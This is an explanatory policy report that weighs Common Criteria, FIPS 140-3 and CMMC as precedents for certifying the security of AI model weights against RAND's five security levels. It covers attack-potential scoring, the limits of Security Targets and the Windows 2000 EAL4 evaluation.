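# Common Criteria, FIPS 140-3 and CMMC as Precedents for Certifying the Security of AI Model Weights

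## What are tiered security certifications, and why consider them for AI model weights?

A tiered security certification is a formal finding, under published rules, that a product or organization meets one of several ranked sets of security requirements. A higher rank is supposed to mean better security, though what counts as better varies. Governments are the main users of these certifications. A ministry that buys smart cards or sends weapon drawings to a machine shop cannot inspect every supplier itself, so it asks for a certificate at a stated level and relies on whoever did the inspection.

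Common Criteria is an international standard, used mostly by government buyers, for IT products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. Its best-known grades are the seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, EAL1 to EAL7, which set how thoroughly a laboratory examines a product.

FIPS 140-3 is a US federal standard for cryptographic modules, which are the hardware, software or firmware that performs cryptography within a defined boundary. The standard is mainly for federal agencies, and it grades modules at four levels according to their protections. The US standards institute NIST and its Canadian counterpart run the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which issues the certificates.

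CMMC, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, grades US defense contractors at three levels according to how well they protect government information on their own systems. The phase that makes outside assessment mandatory was suspended in July 2026.

Similar certification could make sense for the weights of advanced AI models, because outsiders have a stake in how well developers guard them but cannot check for themselves.

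### Why stolen weights are worse than most stolen files

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and producing them accounts for most of the model's cost. RAND (2024), the US research organization whose *Securing AI Model Weights* introduced the five levels discussed below, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). Those figures are old, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a closed model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who steals the weights avoids that cost and needs only computers to run the model on and knowledge of its architecture, the structure fixed before training begins. RAND thought an attacker might infer the architecture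 from the weights.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) studied the theft of training methods and design know-how. A stolen method can improve many future models, but only for a thief with enough computing power, data and engineers to apply it. By contrast, a thief can use a stolen weight file at once, without further research.

The developer also can't rely on its safeguards once the weights are stolen. A company that serves a model over the internet can watch for dangerous requests and close accounts, but those controls don't apply to a stolen copy. Other safeguards are often in the weights themselves, because the model has been trained to refuse certain requests. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that an adversary could strip those safeguards out and redistribute the unconstrained model at scale. The developer can't patch or recall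 the stolen copy, or disable it the way a bank cancels a stolen card number.

The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing press reports about Meta and the French developer Mistral. These findings are compatible if leaks are counted separately from theft, but neither is much evidence of how common espionage is. National security interviewees told RAND that most of the highly resourced state operations they knew of had never become public.

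Model weights are a well-defined thing to protect. They take up terabytes, so copying them is slower and more conspicuous than memorizing an idea. Most users don't need to read the full file, so a developer can put a restrictive interface in front of it. However, a commercial model has to serve customers online at all hours, so its weights can't be kept offline.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND proposed its levels in response to general security frameworks moving away from fixed grades and towards letting each organization set its own requirements. That approach is reasonable when the organization bears the consequences of its mistakes. RAND objected that companies can then reach very different conclusions about what it takes to stop the same attacker, and that this matters when the damage would fall on everyone else. Meanwhile, AI companies had begun to publish policies that tie stronger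 security to more capable models, without defining the security measures concretely.

RAND sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the attacker's people, time, money and prior access. Each security level, SL1 to SL5, is the protection needed against the class with the same number. The table gives shortened versions of RAND's definitions.

| Security level | Attacker it should probably stop | Rough size of one operation | Who might mount it |
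|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority work |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
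| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people of varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for a handful of priorities |

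The budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. RAND describes the classes as thresholds along a continuum.

RAND defines a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that "can likely thwart" its attacker (at SL2 and SL4, most of that attacker's operations), and an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed to" do so. It gives no figure for "likely". It does warn that its estimates of what attackers can do are for a single operation, and that repeated attempts raise the odds of success. As a hypothetical example, if each attempt independently had a one-in-twenty chance of success, at least one of twenty attempts would succeed about 64 percent of the time. According to RAND, the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, though these would not all target one company.

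For each level, RAND also describes a benchmark, a list of the measures it estimates to be the minimum for a system at that level. To build the lists, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 ways of stealing weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and military takeover. Experts then scored how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. RAND assigned defenses against a method to the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 for that method, then adjusted the results after further consultation. The lists therefore rest more on expert judgment than on a formula, and they do not come from trial attacks on finished SL3 or SL4 systems.

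The levels are cumulative, and their requirements increase steeply. SL1 is ordinary good practice, such as multifactor authentication, regular updates and basic staff training. SL2 extends these fundamentals across the whole organization and allows the weights to be stored only on servers, never on staff laptops. At SL3, the developer must assume that an attacker may already be inside, so it restricts who can access the weights, allows access only through hardened software and runs an insider-threat program. At SL4, the most critical protections can no longer rely on software, so hardware must limit how fast data can leave. At SL5, the weights stay on a completely isolated network except when the model is in production use. The number of independent security layers doubles from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND wrote in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5 and that doing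 so would probably require help from the national security community.

These lists draw on existing government schemes. The SL3 benchmark includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171, which CMMC uses to protect sensitive but unclassified government information, and is meant to include those of CMMC Level 3 in future. SL4 adds FedRAMP High, the strictest US baseline for cloud services that handle unclassified federal data. SL5 requires protection equivalent to that of top-secret compartmented intelligence.

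The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and disagreed about details at SL3, but they disagreed in principle about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A certificate at SL4 or SL5 would therefore show that a system meets a benchmark that some experts consider excessive and others consider futile.

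### What a certification regime needs

RAND describes its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attached much the same disclaimer to their own levels in 2026. RAND offers measures for each level but no procedure for certifying that a developer has reached it. A working certification regime has seven parts, and the levels provide a draft of only the first.

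The first part is a standard, which states the holder's obligations precisely enough for two assessors to reach the same answer. Some of RAND's summary entries are far too vague for this. SL3 requires a security team with "general increased capacity" compared with SL2, and SL4 requires the same compared with SL3. Others have started drafting a standard. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out requirements for the top level that build on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for federal systems.

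A certificate's scope is the set of systems, sites, people and configurations it covers. RAND considered five settings in which a model needs protection: training, research, internal use, public access over the internet, and installation at another organization's site. A developer could protect its training cluster well and still lose the model through a forgotten copy in the research environment. RAND stresses that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap against another, so a certificate with a narrow scope could be accurate but tell the reader very little about whether the weights are safe.

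The assessor who then does the checking needs skill, access and some independence from the company under assessment, which often pays for the work. A certification scheme therefore needs a body that authorizes assessors and can remove lax ones, because otherwise companies can choose whichever assessor asks the fewest questions.

The certificate records who passed, at what level, for what scope and on what date. It needs an expiry date because staff leave, networks grow and attackers learn. RAND expects its own benchmarks to need correction over time. The last part is a penalty for false claims, which may be loss of the certificate, loss of a contract or a lawsuit for fraud. Without a penalty, a company caught exaggerating its security would face only embarrassment.

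News coverage from December 2026 shows the problem with using the levels without the rest of a certification scheme. The Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes this to two people familiar with the matter. It adds that Anthropic disputed how the assessments had been characterized, saying that RAND had made them without access to Anthropic's internal systems. *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), from Israel's ynet, also places the companies at level 3 or slightly below it. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) instead describes them as below a "required" level 3 standard, although RAND's levels are not requirements. The assessments may well be right, but none of these accounts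 specifies which systems the assessors examined or what would have counted as a pass, so readers cannot tell how many security measures a company "just below" level 3 is missing.

### Three things a rung can grade

Suppose a bicycle shop sells locks marked with one, two or three stars. The stars might show how strongly the lock is built, with more stars for thicker steel. They might show how thoroughly it was checked, with one star if the manufacturer filled in a form and three if an outside laboratory spent a week attacking the lock. Or they might show what kind of thief it can stop, with one star for a passer-by with pliers and three for a professional with a power saw.

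A lock can easily rate high on one of these scales and low on another. A thin cable lock could earn three stars for checking because the laboratory examined it exhaustively and confirmed that it resists pliers, which is all its maker promised. A massive lock that nobody has ever tested could earn three stars for steel and still have a keyhole that opens with a bent wire. Most buyers think they are reading the thief scale. That rating is also the hardest to award honestly, because someone has to judge what a professional thief can do, and it becomes outdated when power saws get cheaper, even though the lock has not changed.

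Security certifications differ in what their levels measure. Common Criteria assurance levels mainly indicate how rigorously a product was evaluated. Assurance means grounds for confidence that a security claim is true, as distinct from the strength of the protection claimed. FIPS 140-3 levels mostly indicate the strength of the protection, since higher levels require stronger mechanisms in the cryptographic module. Higher CMMC levels bring both more security requirements and, as designed, a more demanding assessor.

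RAND defines each security level by the attacker it should stop, and lists protections for each. The levels include some testing, such as outside security reviews from SL2 and a well-funded team of hired attackers at SL3, but the developer arranges these tests as part of its own defense, and no outsider uses them to decide whether it has reached the level. Certifying a developer at SL4 would therefore mean claiming both that the SL4 measures are in place and working, and that they would probably stop a hundred skilled people with a year, $10 million and the help of a state. A competent assessor with full access could largely establish the first claim, but for the second would have to rely on the same expert opinion that RAND found so divided.

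## What does a Common Criteria assurance level measure?

Evaluation Assurance Levels mainly grade how thoroughly a laboratory examined a product. They also reflect how strong an attacker the product can resist, but this is based on only one part of the evaluation, the vulnerability analysis, and several levels use the same attacker strength.

### From the Orange Book to the 2022 edition

In 1983 the US Department of Defense published the first widely used security grades for computer systems, in a document nicknamed the Orange Book after its cover. Its classes, from lowest to highest, were D, C1, C2, B1, B2, B3 and A1. A higher class usually meant both more security features and closer inspection, so a buyer who wanted close inspection of a simple system had no grade to ask for. The one exception was A1, which required the same features as B3 but also required developers to verify the design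 mathematically.

Under ITSEC, the 1991 joint criteria of France, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK, evaluators described a product's functions and separately graded their confidence in those functions from E0 to E6. North American and European governments then merged their criteria into Common Criteria, which kept this separation and became the international standard ISO/IEC 15408 in 1999.

Common Criteria has two catalogues of requirements. Functional requirements describe what the product does, such as locking an account after repeated wrong passwords or recording who changed a setting. Assurance requirements describe how evaluators examine the product and what evidence the developer must give them, such as design documents, test results or source code. An Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) is a predefined set of assurance requirements and includes no functional requirements. Those appear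 in the Security Target, a document that the vendor normally writes.

Common Criteria (2022), the first major revision since 2017, moved the EALs into a new Part 5, where they are one family of bundles among several. A new Part 4 explains how to write evaluation methods for particular kinds of product. The revision also introduced "exact conformance", which forbids an evaluation from going beyond the claimed requirements, and multi-assurance evaluation, in which a laboratory can examine different parts of a product at different depths. A companion guide, ISO (2022), distinguishes an attack-based approach, in which evaluators look for weaknesses, from a specification-based approach, in which they check a product against detailed requirements. The EALs belong to the attack-based approach, but the US has largely moved to the specification-based one.

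The changeover has been slow. According to *CC 2022 Transition* (2024), from the evaluation laboratory company atsec, most new evaluations had to use the 2022 edition from July 2024, but those with exact conformance could start under the old version until the end of 2026. Meanwhile, ISO (2026) has published a second edition of Part 5.

### What each level adds

The table summarizes the seven levels in the 2022 edition. AVA_VAN is the code for vulnerability analysis, and the last column describes the attacker that the product must resist.

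| Level | Official name | Main evidence added | Vulnerability analysis | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | The laboratory tests the product against its specification and checks the user guidance | AVA_VAN.1 | Basic |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | A basic design, a description of the security architecture and the developer's own test results, some of which the laboratory confirms | AVA_VAN.2 | Basic |
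| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | More complete tests, and controls against tampering during development | AVA_VAN.2 | Basic |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | A complete description of the interfaces, a modular design, and source code or its hardware equivalent | AVA_VAN.3 | Enhanced-Basic |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Design descriptions in a restricted notation, and well-structured internals | AVA_VAN.4 | Moderate |
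| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | A mathematical model of selected security policies, and a simple, layered design | AVA_VAN.5 | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | A mathematical presentation of the high-level design, and laboratory confirmation of all the developer's tests | AVA_VAN.5 | High |

Higher levels require more cooperation from the developer. A laboratory can carry out an EAL1 evaluation without the developer's help, while EAL2 requires design information and test results that a competent developer should already have. According to Common Criteria, EAL4 is the highest level likely to be economical for an existing product line. Above that, the developer probably has to design the product with the evaluation in mind.

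Up to EAL4, the developer can describe the design in ordinary prose. A semiformal description uses a restricted notation with fixed meanings, such as a diagram of every state the product can be in and every permitted move between them. A formal description uses mathematical logic, so that someone can prove that the design obeys a stated policy, for example that no program handling secret files can write to a public one. Such a proof can't establish that the policy was the right one.

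Formal work of this kind is practical only for small products. Common Criteria limits EAL7 in practice to products with "tightly focused security functionality". A device that lets data flow in only one direction could qualify. The full network on which an AI developer trains and runs its models is far too large and changes too often, but a small device that controls what leaves that network might qualify.

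### More scrutiny without more protection

Suppose a firewall passes an EAL2 evaluation and, a year later, an EAL4 evaluation, with the same code and the same list of claimed functions. Buyers now have better grounds for believing the vendor's claims, because a laboratory has read some of the source code and checked how the vendor guards its development site. But the firewall blocks exactly what it blocked before. A competitor's EAL2 firewall could have twice as many security functions and be the better choice.

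EAL4 evaluation assumes an Enhanced-Basic attacker, while EAL2 assumes a Basic one, so a weakness that takes a little more effort to exploit could be acceptable at EAL2 and cause a failure at EAL4. A buyer can therefore conclude that the EAL4 product resisted a somewhat stronger attacker, at least for the functions its vendor chose to claim. Not every higher level assumes a stronger attacker, because the seven levels cover only four classes of attacker. EAL1, EAL2 and EAL3 share the weakest class, and EAL6 and EAL7 share the strongest.

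The federal committee on national security systems has warned that being on the US list of certified products does not by itself make a product secure. The warning appears in *Information Assurance* (2006), a review of the US scheme by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

### What the plus in "EAL4+" means

Vendors often advertise a level with a plus sign, such as EAL4+. The plus means that the evaluation included everything in EAL4 and at least one additional or stricter assurance requirement. Common Criteria calls this augmentation and requires anyone who claims it to justify the addition. A vendor can't drop a requirement and still claim the level.

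The plus sign in EAL4+ doesn't show what the vendor added. A common addition is flaw remediation, which covers how the developer handles reports of security flaws and distributes fixes. This helps customers but does not make the product harder to attack on the day of the evaluation. Another vendor might also reach EAL4+ by replacing AVA_VAN.3 with AVA_VAN.5, which raises the attack potential the product must resist from Enhanced-Basic to High.

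EU rules for certifying digital identity wallets use the second kind of addition. For the hardware that guards a wallet's cryptographic keys, they call for an EAL4 evaluation plus vulnerability analysis comparable to AVA_VAN.5. That hardware would have to withstand a stronger attacker than an ordinary EAL5 product, which needs only AVA_VAN.4. A buyer who cares mostly about resistance to attackers could therefore rank two products in the wrong order by comparing only their EAL numbers.

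### How evaluators score an attack

The five grades of vulnerability analysis differ in how evaluators search for weaknesses and in the attacker they assume. At AVA_VAN.1, evaluators search public sources for weaknesses and test whether these affect the product. At AVA_VAN.2, they also study the developer's design documents, although the assumed attacker is no stronger. At AVA_VAN.3, they also study source code and search more closely in areas that look suspicious. At AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5, they must follow a plan to search all the design evidence systematically.

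A product can still pass if evaluators find a weakness. They first estimate the weakness's attack potential, a score for the effort an attacker would need to exploit it. To calculate the score, they add up points for five factors, following the rules in Common Criteria's manual for evaluators, the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022).

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
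| Elapsed time | Within a day 0; a week 1; two weeks 2; a month 4; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for two, three, four, five and six months; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several distinct fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited or unnecessary access 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
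| Equipment | Standard 0; specialized 4; bespoke 7; several kinds of bespoke equipment 9 |

Elapsed time includes the time needed to find the weakness, develop the attack and carry it out. "Restricted" knowledge is information that the developer shares with other companies under a confidentiality agreement, while only a few individuals hold "critical" knowledge. The window of opportunity covers how long the attacker needs access and how many copies of the product the attack uses up. A "moderate" window means less than a month of access and fewer than 100 copies.

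The total determines which grades the attack defeats. One working attack below the required threshold is enough for the product to fail.

| Score of a working attack | Attack potential | Grades it defeats |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5 |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.3 to AVA_VAN.5 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | None |

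In a hypothetical attack on an encrypted storage drive, an expert (6 points) recovers the key after three weeks of work (4). The attack requires design notes that the manufacturer shares only under a confidentiality agreement (3), about 30 drives to experiment on (4) and equipment for measuring tiny changes in power consumption (4). The total is 21, which falls in the High range. The drive fails AVA_VAN.5 but can still pass AVA_VAN.4.

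Now suppose someone publishes the design notes and a version of the attack that runs on an ordinary laptop. The scores for knowledge and equipment both drop to 0, the total falls to 14, and the drive no longer meets AVA_VAN.4. If clear instructions then let a merely proficient person finish within a week, expertise drops to 3 and time to 1. The total is now 8, and the drive fails every grade even though the drive itself hasn't changed. A certificate based on attack potential can therefore become outdated through the work of people with no connection to the manufacturer.

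The scoring is approximate. The Common Criteria manual describes its point values as "not mathematically proven" and notes that they may need adjusting for different technologies. Evaluators often estimate the effort instead of carrying out the whole attack, and they can choose values between those in the table. Weaknesses that each look hard to exploit may be much easier to exploit in combination. European authorities have separate scoring guidance for some hardware, including *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

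Even the manual's worked example doesn't quite follow its table. In the example, users unlock a terminal with a number of four to six digits, without repeated digits or runs such as 7654. If everyone chooses four digits, there are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 numbers without repeated digits, and removing the 14 runs leaves 5,026. The terminal locks after six wrong guesses but resets its count after five minutes, so an attacker can make 60 guesses an hour without locking it and will need about 42 hours on average. The manual gives this attack a score of 1. The table would give it 2, with one point for taking more than a day and one for needing easy access. The manual also places the attack below Basic, although Basic starts at 0. The terminal would fail either way, but the difference between 13 and 14 points determines whether a product passes AVA_VAN.3.

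The Swedish defense procurement agency, FMV, which houses the country's certification body, notes that an evaluation at AVA_VAN.2, the vulnerability analysis level used in EAL2, doesn't consider attacks that require Moderate attack potential or more. If an EAL2 report lists no such attacks, that isn't evidence that the product can withstand them.

### How this scale differs from RAND's

Attack potential and RAND's operational capacity classes both grade security by the attacker's capability. An attack-potential score rates one attack on one product, while RAND's classes describe everything an institution can put into an operation against a company, which might include hacking, bribery and burglary at the same time.

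The two scales also use different units. RAND counts people and money, neither of which has a row in the Common Criteria table. Several proficient people working together still score as "proficient", and any attack that takes more than six months receives 19 points for time, whether it takes seven months or five years. An OC4 operation and an OC5 one would therefore score almost the same, despite the tenfold difference in people.

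A rough conversion suggests that the Common Criteria scale also stops short of RAND's most capable attackers. If an OC3 team of ten experienced professionals spent five months on one attack (15 points), using experts in different fields (8) and specialized equipment (4), the attack would score 27. That score is Beyond High, so a product vulnerable to this attack could still pass AVA_VAN.5. The comparison is imperfect because the resources RAND assumes for an attacker have to cover the whole operation, including getting in and getting the data out. Still, passing AVA_VAN.5 would be weak evidence that a product could withstand an OC4 attacker, let alone OC5.

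Attack scores can also overstate how hard an attack is for an insider. Suppose an attack takes an expert (6) two weeks (2) and requires critical knowledge (11) and difficult access (10). For an outsider it scores 29, which is too high to fail a product at any grade. For an employee who already has the knowledge and access, it scores only 8, which is Basic. A Security Target can specify that attackers have particular knowledge or access, so Common Criteria can cover insiders if the person writing the Security Target thinks to include them. RAND's definition of OC3 includes insiders, which makes them harder to leave out.

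Unlike RAND's levels, the Common Criteria method has a rule for deciding who fails. Two laboratories that disagree about the storage drive can compare their scores for each factor to see whether they differ about the time, the equipment or something else.

### The EU's two grades

The EU bases its own grades on vulnerability analysis. The European Common Criteria-based cybersecurity certification scheme (EUCC) is the first certification scheme that the EU adopted under its cybersecurity framework (Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro, 2026). It issues certificates at two levels. According to Viou (2026), writing for the French forum CyberCercle, "substantial" covers AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2, and "high" covers AVA_VAN.3 to AVA_VAN.5.

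Viou thinks this makes the grades easier for buyers to read, because the label depends directly on the depth of the vulnerability analysis. That improves on an EAL, whose number also reflects documentation and development practices. But a product can earn "high" whether it resists only Enhanced-Basic attacks or also High ones. The hypothetical storage drive would still qualify for "high" after the 14-point attack became public, provided its certificate claimed only AVA_VAN.3. A buyer worried about capable attackers would need to check the AVA_VAN grade.

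According to atsec's *One Year of EUCC*, national schemes in the EU could no longer issue new Common Criteria certificates from the start of March 2026, which leaves EUCC as the only scheme with mutual recognition across the EU. The scheme is still small. The online database *EUCC*, from sec-certs, lists 36 certificate records, including Cisco network switches certified in the Netherlands and passport software certified in France. By comparison, atsec alone had completed more than 238 evaluations under the Swedish, German and Italian schemes since 2002. ENISA has also sought participants for trial evaluations that link EUCC to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products.

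The European Commission's December 2025 amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), addresses certificates that become outdated. If the threats change while the product stays the same, the certification body can reassess the product and either confirm the certificate or withdraw it and possibly issue one with a different scope. If the product changes, minor changes need only maintenance, while major ones, such as fixing an exploitable vulnerability, should trigger a new evaluation. This caution makes sense because a fix can introduce new flaws, but a vendor that makes its product safer may face another evaluation as a result.

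The amendment also requires ENISA to publish the Security Target for each certificate, with an English version, so anyone comparing two "high" certificates will be able to see what each vendor claimed.

### How long an evaluation takes and what it costs

The best official account of evaluation cost and time is 20 years old. GAO collected figures from US laboratories for EAL2, EAL3 and EAL4 and plotted them on scales that ran to $350,000 and 25 months. The vendor and the laboratory negotiated the price, which depended on the level, the number of functions in the Security Target and the product's design. A vendor could reduce the code the laboratory had to examine by confining the product's security functions to a few modules.

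Much of the delay came before testing began. Laboratory officials told GAO that vendors took about six months on average to prepare the required documents. In Nextgov's *GAO* (2006), a news report on the review, Cisco's Daniel Kent described 10 to 18 months as common for the whole process and six months as the ideal maximum. Such figures are hard to compare because laboratories counted from the signing of the contract to the end of testing, whereas vendors counted from their decision to seek a certificate until they received it.

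Recent figures are less reliable. Trust Atlas' *Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408)*, an undated guide for technology buyers, puts the cost at $100,000 to more than $1 million and the usual duration at 12 to 24 months, but gives no source. These figures are in the same range as the older ones, though, so there is little sign that evaluations have become quick or cheap.

For many products, the delay is a bigger problem than the price. Ten of the 18 federal agencies that told GAO they had bought evaluated products complained that the products on the US list were not the latest versions. Those agencies often had to choose between the version a laboratory had examined and the version with the newest fixes.

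## Who decides what a Common Criteria certificate covers?

The vendor has traditionally decided what a certificate covers. It writes the Security Target, or pays a contractor to write it, and the laboratory tests only the claims in that document. The US scheme has since removed much of this choice by requiring vendors to follow a Protection Profile, a shared set of requirements for one type of product.

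### How a Security Target can narrow the test

Microsoft's *Windows 2000 Security Target* (2002) led to an EAL4 certificate and then to a public argument about how much the certificate meant. Like any Security Target, it starts by defining the boundary of the product, and the laboratory examines only what is inside. Microsoft included the operating system and the computer running it but left out e-mail services, web applications, firewall functions and the service that issues digital certificates, so a serious flaw in the mail service would not have counted against the product.

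The vendor also lists the threats the product should counter. Microsoft listed nine, including fake login screens that collect passwords and tampering with audit logs. None specifically concerned malicious software that a legitimate user installs by mistake.

Assumptions are conditions that the customer has to provide. Microsoft assumed that administrators were competent and not hostile, that users were cooperative and that the computers were in rooms with controlled access. It also assumed that every other system the computers communicated with was under the same management and followed the same security rules. A vendor can use an assumption to exclude a difficult attack from the evaluation, because the laboratory doesn't check whether the assumption holds at any customer's site. If the vendor assumes honest administrators, the product can't fail the evaluation because of an attack by a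 dishonest one.

The vendor then chooses which security functions to claim. Microsoft's claims included access control, user identification, audit logs and file encryption. A vendor can leave a weak feature out of its claims unless a profile or another requirement makes it necessary.

Finally, the certificate applies to a particular configuration. For Windows 2000, this meant three editions with Service Pack 3 and one named hotfix, on eight listed models of Compaq and Dell computers. A customer who installed the next security patch no longer had the configuration the laboratory had tested. Sun Microsystems had a similar problem with its Solaris 8 operating system. In The Register's *How to get certified security for Win2k, by Microsoft* (2002), Sun's Jane Medefesser said the first release had passed in November 2000, but an update that supported new hardware needed another evaluation.

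None of these choices changes the EAL, which determines only how thoroughly the laboratory examines what remains in scope. Suppose a firewall's web page for administrators has a serious flaw. The vendor could put the page outside the boundary, assume that only trusted people can reach it, or specify a configuration with the page switched off. The firewall could earn EAL4 in all three cases, and customers who used the page would still be exposed to the flaw.

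The standard itself acknowledges the risk. ISO/IEC describes it as "intentionally flexible" and cautions that evaluating irrelevant security properties can produce "meaningless evaluation results".

### Windows 2000 and its friendly users

Microsoft (2002) announced that Windows 2000 had earned certification for "the broadest set of real-world scenarios yet achieved by any operating system". Most of the assumptions behind that certification came from the US National Security Agency's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), which updated the Orange Book's 1985 requirements for class C2. The profile was meant for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needed protection from accidents and casual attempts to break the rules. It explicitly excluded determined attempts by hostile, well-funded attackers.

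The profile listed no threats and required only EAL3. Microsoft added its nine threats, some encryption features and a higher assurance level. But a higher level doesn't add protection, and most of the requirements still came from a profile written for users who are assumed not to be hostile.

Jonathan Shapiro, an operating system researcher at Johns Hopkins University, made this his main complaint in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*. He translated the profile's limits into everyday advice, telling users not to connect the computer to the internet, not to run e-mail, and not to install software unless they completely trusted its developer. In his view, Microsoft had spent millions of dollars to give buyers strong confidence that Windows met an inadequate set of requirements.

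Shapiro also thought EAL4 involved weak scrutiny. He compared it to a financial audit in which the auditor checks that all the paperwork is there but never checks the numbers, and claimed that evaluators didn't have to examine the software at all.

The second complaint was wrong. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, pointed out that EAL4 required evaluators to read a sample of the code, run their own tests and search for vulnerabilities. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs the US scheme, supports this in its *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002). The report describes how the laboratory ran Microsoft's full set of automated tests on five configurations and wrote additional tests for areas Microsoft had covered poorly. Still, the laboratory decided how much code to read, and the EAL4 rules of the time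 required resistance only to attackers with low attack potential.

Jarvis conceded that the profile's requirements were not enough to protect a computer connected to the internet, but replied that nobody had said they were. The Security Target was public, and buyers were supposed to compare it with their own needs. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003) compared the certificate to a Good Housekeeping seal, which confirms that a product has the features it advertises but not that a buyer needs those features. Microsoft reprinted the assumptions about cooperative users and non-hostile administrators in its public guide, *Chapter 3. Administering Windows 2000 Security*.

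This is a good defense against a charge of concealment. The Register found the main restrictions within two days of the announcement, and noted that other manufacturers' certificates had similar ones. Microsoft's boast about "real-world scenarios" may have been true by comparison with Windows NT, which had earlier passed an Orange Book evaluation only on the condition that it wasn't connected to a network. But the defense works only if buyers read and understand a technical document of about 100 pages. Someone who saw only "EAL4" couldn't have known that the certificate assumed friendly users.

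Microsoft also had few good alternatives. Shapiro acknowledged that the profile was the most complete one available for operating systems and that commercial Unix systems were no better. Jarvis disagreed that it was the most complete, because a stricter profile existed for systems that enforce central rules about who may see what. But he thought Windows could not have met that profile.

Even a fixed profile left room to negotiate. The profile required a way for administrators to choose which events to log and a way to search the log afterwards. Windows 2000 had only the search feature. Microsoft and the laboratory objected to the requirement for both, and NIAP decided that the profile was meant to require only one.

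The profile also called for checks that the underlying hardware was working correctly. Microsoft and the laboratory argued that this didn't apply because Microsoft had included the hardware in the product, which left nothing underneath for the product to depend on. NIAP agreed after "considerable discussion". Including the hardware therefore removed a requirement, although a wider boundary would normally mean more testing.

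### The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory

In both disputes, the laboratory sided with the vendor, which had chosen it and was paying its fee. The laboratory belonged to SAIC, a large government contractor that had also prepared the Security Target for Microsoft. SAIC was therefore checking a product against claims it had helped to write, though this doesn't show that the evaluation was poor.

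The security engineer Ross Anderson made the best-known argument against this arrangement, which appears in his textbook chapter *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020). Under the Orange Book, the NSA evaluated products that the government wanted to use, so the examiner had a reason to find flaws. But evaluations could take two or three years, at the taxpayer's expense, and the products were obsolete by the end. The European ITSEC criteria let vendors arrange their own evaluations instead, and Common Criteria adopted that model. According to Anderson, vendors then looked for the laboratory that would ask the fewest questions, charge the least or finish the soonest.

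Anderson and Fuloria, in *Certification and Evaluation*, compared this to British school-leaving exams, where several companies compete and schools prefer the easiest exam. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, added that laboratories with high standards complained that those standards lost them business.

The usual reply is that a government body makes the final decision, not the laboratory. As Murdoch and colleagues acknowledged, this body grants the certificate after reading the laboratory's report, and it can take away the license of a laboratory that does poor work. For Windows 2000, NIAP assigned validators from the Aerospace Corporation, who attended meetings and reviewed test plans, successive drafts of the Security Target and some of the evidence. NIAP is still responsible for overseeing evaluations and validating their results (DoD Office of Inspector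 General, 2025).

Anderson answered that governments have incentives too. In the late 1990s, the UK and Germany objected that French proposals for digital tachographs, which record how long truck drivers have been driving, were insecure. The French side wrote a Protection Profile that suited its industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. The UK then had to either accept the French proposals or publicly challenge a laboratory it had licensed. Anderson and Fuloria report that the UK accepted the proposals.

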